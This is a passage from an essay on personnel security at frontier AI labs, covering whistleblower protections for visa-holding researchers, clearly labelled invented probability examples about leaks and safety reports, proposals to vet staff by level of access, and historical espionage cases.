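*California SB 53* (2025) bars developers of frontier models from punishing employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a serious danger. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's safety and transparency rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as the possibility of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.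 A warning that a model might help thieves steal $200 million would fall below that threshold.

Anthropic supported the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that critics say late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection. The final text protects only employees, so a contractor who finds a dangerous flaw in training data cannot rely on it.

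SB 53's protection also depends on whom the employee tells. The law protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate or fix the problem. It does not include outside evaluators such as METR. If OpenAI did dismiss Korbak for how he talked to METR, this part of the law would probably not protect those conversations, however important they were for safety. Balesni's discussions with board members might qualify, but only if they disclosed a danger or violation that the law covers.

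The law gives fairly strong protection to employees who do qualify. They have to show that their report contributed to the punishment, and the company then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way for legitimate, independent reasons. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports every quarter with their directors, except any director a report accuses. That exception would matter if, for example, an executive had secretly made a model loyal to himself.

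### Whether the law helps someone who loses status

SB 53 does not mention immigration. A dismissed visa holder can sue like anyone else, but a lawsuit can last years and the grace period lasts at most 60 days, so a researcher could win compensation long after leaving the US.

A temporary injunction is more promising. An employee can ask for one before trial, and the judge must consider whether the punishment would discourage other employees from using their rights. If the judge quickly ordered the company to keep the researcher employed, they might keep their visa. But a California judge cannot order the federal immigration service to extend it, and the company can still dismiss the employee for unrelated conduct, the reason OpenAI gives for its own dismissals.

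Under federal immigration law, an H-1B worker who suffers retaliation for reporting that an employer broke the visa programme's rules on wages and working conditions may be able to stay and look for another job. Congress could extend this narrow protection to workers who report dangerous AI models.

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" threat to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues prefer this standard to California's because an employee would not have to predict a catastrophe. Congress had not passed either version when they wrote in August.

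These proposals would help visa holders prove retaliation but would not give them more time in the country. California's protections could also disappear before the proposals become law. A bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and California's SB 53 gives way to federal law wherever the two conflict. SB 53's whistleblower chapter might survive, depending on the draft's final wording.

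### A made-up example of leaks and reports

A lab that restricts access to a model reduces the number of people who could leak it, but also the number who could notice and report a fault. As an invented example, suppose each person with access independently has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking something important in a year and, if the model has a serious fault, a 2 percent chance of reporting it that year.

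If each of *n* people has a chance *p* of doing something, the chance that at least one does it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The last column shows the result if fear halves each person's chance of reporting, from 2 percent to 1 percent.

| People with access | Chance of a leak | Chance of a report | Chance of a report if willingness halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 64% | 39% |
| 100 | 10% | 87% | 63% |
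| 500 | 39% | nearly 100% | 99% |

Expanding access from 50 people to 100 adds 23 percentage points to the chance that someone reports the fault and about 5 to the chance of a leak. Expanding it from 100 to 500 adds only 13 points to the chance of a report but about 30 to the chance of a leak, so on these numbers very wide access is not worth the added risk. Fear reduces the chance of a report most in small teams. A frightened team of 100 is about as likely to report the fault as a confident team of 50.

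Now suppose that 15 of the 50 people hold work visas and are half as willing to report as the others. The chance of a report is then about 58 percent. If the lab removes them to improve security, the chance of a leak falls from 5 percent to 3 percent, but the chance of a report also falls, to 51 percent. If the lab helps them get green cards and they become as willing to report as everyone else, the chance of a report rises to 64 percent. Replacing them with 15 equally capable citizens would also raise it to 64 percent, if the lab could find them.

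### When people do not act independently

The figures for large teams depend heavily on people noticing and reporting faults independently, which is unlikely in practice. If a well-known dismissal frightens everyone at once, 500 people may be as silent as 50. If there were a 50 percent chance of everyone staying silent, the chance of a report could never exceed 50 percent, however many people had access. People in a large team may also assume that somebody else has already reported the fault, or all miss it because they learned to test models the same way.

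Leaks can also be connected. A hacker who takes over one employee's account can use it to deceive others, and a foreign intelligence service can recruit several colleagues at once, as with sabotage. Such connections can make leaks less frequent than the table implies but more damaging when they happen.

The theft of model weights also can't be undone, whereas managers can ignore a safety report. A lab with 500 employees brave enough to report safety problems might still suffer all the leaks without becoming any safer if its chief executive is indifferent.

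### Small vetted teams and larger, more varied ones

Small teams can be better at safety than the table suggests. Managers may tell 50 trusted people things they would not tell 500, and someone who understands the whole system is more likely to recognise a fault. If each of the 50 had a 5 percent chance of reporting it instead of 2 percent, the chance of at least one report would be 92 percent. Careful selection of staff and a manager who welcomes bad news could therefore raise the chance of a report by more than doubling the team would.

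Vetting could also make staff less likely to speak up about safety. If a lab treats disagreement as a sign of disloyalty, it will select people who keep quiet. Vetted staff have an extra reason to be cautious, because losing a security clearance may shut them out of similar jobs elsewhere.

Secrecy nearly caused an accident during the American atomic bomb project, as Richard Feynman recounts in *Los Alamos from Below*. Emilio Segrè, a physicist who had settled in America after Fascist Italy passed its racial laws, visited the uranium plant at Oak Ridge and saw workers handling uranium solution in a way that would become dangerous once the uranium was purer. The workers did not know that a chain reaction needs much less uranium in water, because the Army had kept the physics from them. The Army agreed to explain only after the Los Alamos laboratory insisted. But two of the project's physicists,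 the German-born Briton Klaus Fuchs and the American Theodore Hall, gave bomb designs to the Soviet Union.

Variety among staff helps when people notice different things. A native speaker of Mandarin is more likely to spot that a model behaves worse in Chinese, and a former hacker may recognise an attack that a mathematician would miss. Nationality is only a rough guide to such differences, and there is no direct evidence that a lab with more nationalities builds safer models.

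Outside auditors can make up for some of a small team's weaknesses because they do not depend on the lab for a visa or a salary, though they do depend on it for access. Korbak and colleagues want OpenAI to keep Sam Altman's September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They fear that OpenAI will use their own dismissals as a reason to limit METR's work.

A lab can also avoid much of the trade-off by separating permission to copy a model from permission to examine it. If 20 people could reach the weights while 500 could question the model and read its test results, the chance of one of those 20 leaking the weights would be about 2 percent a year on the figures above. Someone would still almost certainly report any fault visible from outside, if people acted independently. But some faults are visible only in the weights or the training data, and some test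 results would help an attacker. For those, the lab would still have to choose a small group and make sure its members could speak up without risking their jobs or visas.

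## A proposal to vet staff by access instead of nationality

A lab that lets only a small group access a model's weights has to decide whom to include. In July 2026 Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, who had earlier studied how export law applies to AI models' answers, published a proposal in Just Security. They want labs to check people more thoroughly the more damage they could do with their access. Labs would still need export licences for some foreign staff, but in most cases a person's contacts and conduct would count for more than their nationality.

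### Technology control plans for AI labs

Each lab would write a technology control plan, as chipmakers, arms makers and universities have done for decades. BIS looks for six things in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. A chipmaker's plan might keep a design on one server, name the 30 engineers who may open it and record each time one of them does.

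Khawam and Schnabel think AI labs should log staff prompts to internal models and the models' outputs. A list of who opened which file is not enough, because a model can produce controlled information that nobody has stored. The logs would deter misuse, help labs detect violations and give them evidence if they have to report one to the government.

The logs would also create a security problem, since they would contain the dangerous answers. The lab would have to guard them as carefully as the model, and a foreign engineer on the security team might receive controlled technology by reading one. The lab would also have to review the logs. Google's logs recorded Linwei Ding's uploads long before anyone at the company looked at them.

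### From ordinary staff to those who can move the weights

Most employees would get only a basic check of their legal status and of whether they are on government lists of restricted people and organisations. These employees would include the accountants and probably most of the engineers who design the chatbot's app.

People would get a deeper review of their foreign contacts if they use unreleased models or test whether a model can help with cyberattacks or chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Khawam and Schnabel base this on the arms rules, which screen for "substantive contacts" with countries such as China. These can include contact with ordinary citizens of those countries.

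The few people who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would fill in a detailed questionnaire about matters such as their finances and foreign ties. The lab would keep checking them for as long as they had access, so it might discover a large new debt or an undeclared second job years after they joined.

The contacts review could easily turn into a nationality test. A Chinese researcher who phones her mother in Nanjing every Sunday and flies home each New Year has regular travel to China and continuing contact with Chinese nationals. The arms rules presume that someone with such contacts is a risk. A lab that copied that presumption would exclude nearly every Chinese citizen and many Americans who have family in China. For the proposal to work as intended, reviewers have to ask what the contacts are and who could exploit them.

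### The SEAD-4 guidelines and the SL5 standard

For the top group, Khawam and Schnabel suggest adapting Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD-4), the criteria that the US government has used since June 2017 to decide who may see classified information. Its 13 guidelines cover subjects including foreign influence, debt, drug use, crime and carelessness with secrets. Officials weigh everything reliable they know about a person, good and bad, an approach that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's *The Adjudicative Process* (2021) calls the "whole-person concept".

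Under the guideline on foreign influence, quoted by the law firm Tully Legal, foreign relatives, business or property are a concern if they divide someone's loyalty or leave that person open to being "manipulated or induced" to help a foreign government. Officials apply the guideline mostly to US citizens, because foreign nationals generally cannot get a security clearance. So the government already accepts that foreign ties can make a citizen a security risk but don't always do so, even when the tie is a brother in Wuhan.

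SEAD-4 would need changes to suit a company. It requires officials to resolve any doubt in favour of national security, which makes sense for nuclear secrets but might exclude many good researchers at a company. Government investigators can also consult police and intelligence files that a company cannot see.

The Security Level 5 (SL5) standard is a plan for securing the whole lab. Its name comes from a scale that the research organisation RAND published in 2024, whose fifth level is meant to withstand the most capable governments. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposed a national programme to reach that level that would include personnel security. A task force is now writing the standard and has a working group on personnel, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* assumes that attackers can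 spend up to $1 billion on an operation.

SL5 also ties checks to access, but with five levels of sensitivity instead of Khawam and Schnabel's three groups, as set out in *Security Architecture*. The task force still lists personnel vetting as an open question. SEAD-4 and SL5 could complement each other, since SEAD-4 has criteria for judging a person and SL5 includes network and hardware controls that could limit the damage if that judgement is wrong.

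### The government's offer to help with vetting

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The order against Anthropic came a week later. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the National Security Agency 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced AI.

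Trump listed help with personnel vetting among the things these partnerships "may include", along with shared intelligence about threats and better security for data centres. A lab can therefore decline the help, and the agencies could meet the deadline without vetting anybody. The memorandum does not mention foreign employees. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had already recommended in 2025 that the government help AI builders screen personnel.

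Two months after the deadline, no agency seems to have announced a vetting scheme for lab staff, though one may exist in private. In August, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported that many details of a new government process for advanced AI remained confidential. At the end of September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 30 November, *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) was still arguing that Washington must stop treating the labs' security as a private business decision.

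Official policy on foreign talent has moved closer to Khawam and Schnabel's position. In August the White House issued a science strategy that promised to attract and keep "top-tier global talent" in fields that matter to national security. In *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research*, Graham (2026) calls this a departure from the previous year's National Security Strategy, which said that global talent undercut American workers.

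The labs have tightened their own checks. OpenAI had reportedly increased its vetting of staff by July 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). Constantin, summarising a Financial Times report, writes that Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its staff. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit the building that houses the Superintelligence Lab.

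Government vetting would give these companies access to intelligence they cannot collect themselves. But a lab would have to trust the agencies with details of its employees' private lives, and one of those agencies is the Pentagon, which Anthropic is fighting in court. An official who wanted to pressure a lab could start finding problems with its researchers.

### California's law on background reports

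Most frontier labs are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act restricts background checks. An employer that asks an outside agency to report on someone's character or way of life must tell the person what the inquiry covers, get their written permission and let them request a copy of the report.

Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer who co-founded the 2430 Group to help companies resist economic espionage, told senators in April that this prevents companies from checking staff for foreign influence. "A counterintelligence assessment is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate," he wrote in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee* (Lyons, 2026). A spy who reads the assessment learns what the investigators know and perhaps who told them.

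"Prevents" is too strong, though. The law mainly covers reports from outside agencies, so a lab's own investigators have more freedom. The notice and consent rules also don't apply when an employer orders a report because it suspects misconduct. These rules would obstruct routine checks on everyone in a sensitive job, but they would not have stopped Google from hiring investigators once it learned about Ding's company.

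Lyons wants Congress to override the California law so that technology companies can check employees for foreign influence. Khawam and Schnabel prefer a narrower change that would lift only the procedural requirements, and only for defined sensitive jobs. Congress might also have to amend federal law, because the Fair Credit Reporting Act generally requires an employer to show a candidate an outside agency's report before rejecting them based on it.

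These rules protect people from mistakes. Thousands of people are called Wang Wei, so a report might confuse a candidate with a namesake who works for the Chinese army. A candidate who sees the report can correct it.

Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the lab only a recommendation. That would protect the sources, but neither the lab nor the candidate could catch a mistake such as confusing two people named Wang Wei. People who are refused a security clearance can usually get written reasons and appeal. Trump's memorandum creates no such right for lab staff, so Congress or the agencies would have to add one.

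### Five thieves among 5,000 staff

Suppose, as an invented example, that a lab has 5,000 staff, of whom 2,000 are foreign nationals. Five of the staff would steal its secrets if they could, and four of those five are foreign nationals. That is 0.2 percent of foreign nationals and 0.03 percent of everyone else, so a foreign national is six times as likely to be a would-be thief. But if the lab excluded all its foreign nationals, it would lose 1,996 innocent people and still employ one would-be thief.

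Exclusion would remove 499 innocent people for every thief. If losing each of them cost the lab $1 million, exclusion would be better than doing nothing once a theft cost more than about $500 million. The theft of a frontier model might well cost that much.

The lab could also check everyone's background. Suppose a review flags 60 percent of thieves and 5 percent of honest people. Among all 5,000 staff, it would flag three thieves and about 250 honest people, so roughly one in 84 of those flagged would be a thief. A flag can therefore justify looking more closely at someone, but not dismissing them.

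Now suppose the lab lets only 100 people reach the weights, and 40 of them are foreign nationals. If access were assigned at random, each thief would have a 2 percent chance of being in this group. Thieves would probably try to get in, so assume the chance is 20 percent. The review would reduce this to 8 percent. The table shows the chance that the thieves could then take the weights, if each thief's chance of being in the group is independent of the others'.

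| Policy for the 100 people with access | Chance that thieves can take the weights | People barred for their nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Review only | 34% | None |
| Review, and no foreign nationals | 8% | About 40 |
| Review, and two people must approve any copy | 5% | None |

Barring foreign nationals from this small group helps a great deal and excludes far fewer people than barring them from the company. Requiring a second person's approval helps slightly more and excludes nobody. Theft would then take two thieves in the group, and the 5 percent figure is based on the assumption that they would find each other and cooperate. If the lab did both, only one thief would be left in this example, so the weights would be safe. The lab would have to decide whether removing the last 5 percent is worth losing 40 experienced people.

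Real labs do not know any of these numbers, and, as with sabotage, a foreign intelligence service could supply both accomplices.

### Convicted spies by birthplace

The best-known figures on spies in the United States suggest the sixfold difference in the example is about right nationwide. In a 2021 study for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours immigration, Alex Nowrasteh identified 1,485 people who committed espionage or related crimes between 1990 and 2019. He estimated the yearly chance of being caught for such a crime at about one in 2.2 million for foreign-born people in the United States and one in 13.1 million for people born there.

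In a study for the Pentagon's personnel security research centre, Katherine Herbig found that about a third of the American citizens who began spying after 1990 were naturalised. Naturalised citizens were well under a tenth of the population, so they were overrepresented, although most of the spies were born in the United States.

Both researchers classified people by birthplace, so their figures include naturalised Americans, whom a ban on foreign nationals would not affect. The figures leave out spies who were never caught, as do prosecutions of engineers. Rates of spying may also differ between AI researchers and the general population, because AI researchers have access to far more that is worth stealing.

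China is implicated in roughly 60 percent of trade-secret theft cases, and about 80 percent of economic espionage prosecutions involve conduct that would benefit Beijing, according to FBI figures reported by Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school. These figures describe who gains from the crime. They are sometimes taken as evidence about Chinese employees, but people of any nationality can steal for China.

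In the first case in Lyons's testimony, the Chinese company Sinovel recruited an employee of American Superconductor in 2011 to hand over source code that controlled wind turbines. American Superconductor lost more than $1 billion in market value and about two-thirds of its staff. The employee was a Serbian who worked in Austria, so a ban on Chinese staff would not have stopped him.

### The Manhattan Project's spies

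The American atomic bomb project relied heavily on foreign scientists, and its spies included both foreign-born and American-born staff. Klaus Fuchs was born in Germany, became a British subject and came to Los Alamos with a British team. Theodore Hall and David Greenglass were born in New York. None of the three was a Soviet citizen, but all of them passed information about the bomb to the Soviet Union, mainly out of sympathy with communism.

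A ban on foreign-born staff would have excluded Fuchs, whose information was probably the most valuable. It would also have excluded Enrico Fermi, who built the first nuclear reactor, Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, and Emilio Segrè, who noticed the danger at Oak Ridge.

Better vetting might have caught two of the three. British security officers had a report that Fuchs was a communist but cleared him anyway, and the Americans relied on that clearance. Greenglass, an Army machinist, had belonged to the Young Communist League, and his brother-in-law Julius Rosenberg recruited him. Hall would have been harder to catch, because he was a teenager with little past to investigate and he approached the Soviets only after he started work.

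George Koval would have been the hardest spy for a nationality rule to catch. He was born in Iowa, moved to the Soviet Union with his family in 1932 and returned in 1940 as an agent of Soviet military intelligence. The US Army later assigned him to the bomb project's plants. Checking his nationality would not have raised suspicion, but his eight years in the Soviet Union would have if anyone had found out about them.

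### What vetting can miss

People who favour exclusion can fairly point out that a background check mostly covers the past. A foreign government may recruit someone years after they join, or threaten a relative of someone who has done nothing wrong. Lyons lists family pressure and bans on leaving the country among the ways China coerces its own citizens. Constantin reports that Anthropic, in the filing for its stock market listing, warned that state-backed groups could put pressure on its staff after they join. Continuous vetting might find evidence of a bribe in an employee's bank account, but a threat to a relative would not show up there.

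Foreign backgrounds are also harder to check. An investigator can visit a candidate's old neighbours in Ohio but not easily in Chengdu. Constantin quotes another warning from Anthropic's filing that people using false identities have applied for its jobs. If a lab cannot check someone properly, refusing them the most sensitive access is a reasonable precaution.

Vetting has failed badly even at the CIA. Aldrich Ames, an officer there who began selling secrets to Moscow in 1985, passed two lie-detector tests while he was doing it. Ames was born in Wisconsin, so a citizens-only rule would have let him in. His case supports limiting what any one person can take.

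The same limits help when a foreign government puts pressure on an employee's relatives. If copying the weights takes two people, the government cannot get them by threatening one engineer's father. A review of family ties would also identify people who might need help, including naturalised Americans with parents in China.

Lyons wants researchers who come under pressure from China to be able to report it and "receive protection rather than prosecution", possibly with immigration benefits. A lab could also promise to move the person to other work at the same pay. Without such protections, an employee on a visa might keep quiet.

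Lyons takes the threat from China very seriously, but he told senators that he did not recommend outright bans on Chinese students, according to the Coalition for Prosperous America's *On Capitol Hill, China Themes Increasingly Center on Trade Theft*. In his written testimony, he called America's ability to attract foreign talent, including Chinese talent, one of its most decisive advantages.

The case for excluding foreign staff is strongest for a job in which one person could copy the weights alone and a hostile government could threaten that person's close family. Even then, a lab would do better to ensure that no job lets one person copy the weights alone, because an American could sell them too.

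### Whether it would have caught Ding and Alfozan

Vetting at hiring would probably have missed Ding. Google hired him in 2019, three years before the Chinese start-up Rongshu offered him a job, and nothing in the prosecutors' account suggests that he was planning a theft when he joined.

Later checks would have had a better chance of catching him. Ding spent about five months in China from October 2022, held shares in one Chinese company and founded another. A review of contacts covers these things. He would presumably have lied about them, as he later did to Google's investigator, but he had also been presenting his company to investors, and someone who searched for his name in Chinese might have discovered this before Google did.

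Whether Ding would have faced such a review depends on how the lab grouped its staff by access. Khawam and Schnabel reserve the strictest checks for people who could move weights or disable safeguards, and Ding worked on chips and data-centre software. A lab that followed their examples literally might have given him only a basic check. Logs of questions to a model would not have helped, since he copied text from files into a notes application.

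The proposal would have helped less in the case of Abdulrahman Alfozan, whom prosecutors accuse of bugging a conference room at OpenAI. If he was a permanent resident, as the Washington Post reported, he would have passed a check of legal status. As an engineer on the product team, he might never have faced a deeper check. Even a contacts review copied from the arms rules would not have covered his alleged links to a Saudi royal, because those rules do not single out Saudi Arabia. SEAD-4 covers ties to any country, but Khawam and Schnabel would use it only for the most sensitive jobs.

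Vetting by access also assumes that people stay within the access they are given, and a hidden microphone lets them exceed it. Against this kind of attack, physical security matters more than a questionnaire. Researchers interviewed by DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*, called for tighter controls on what employees can reach. Some OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the company's security practices before it launched ChatGPT in 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026).
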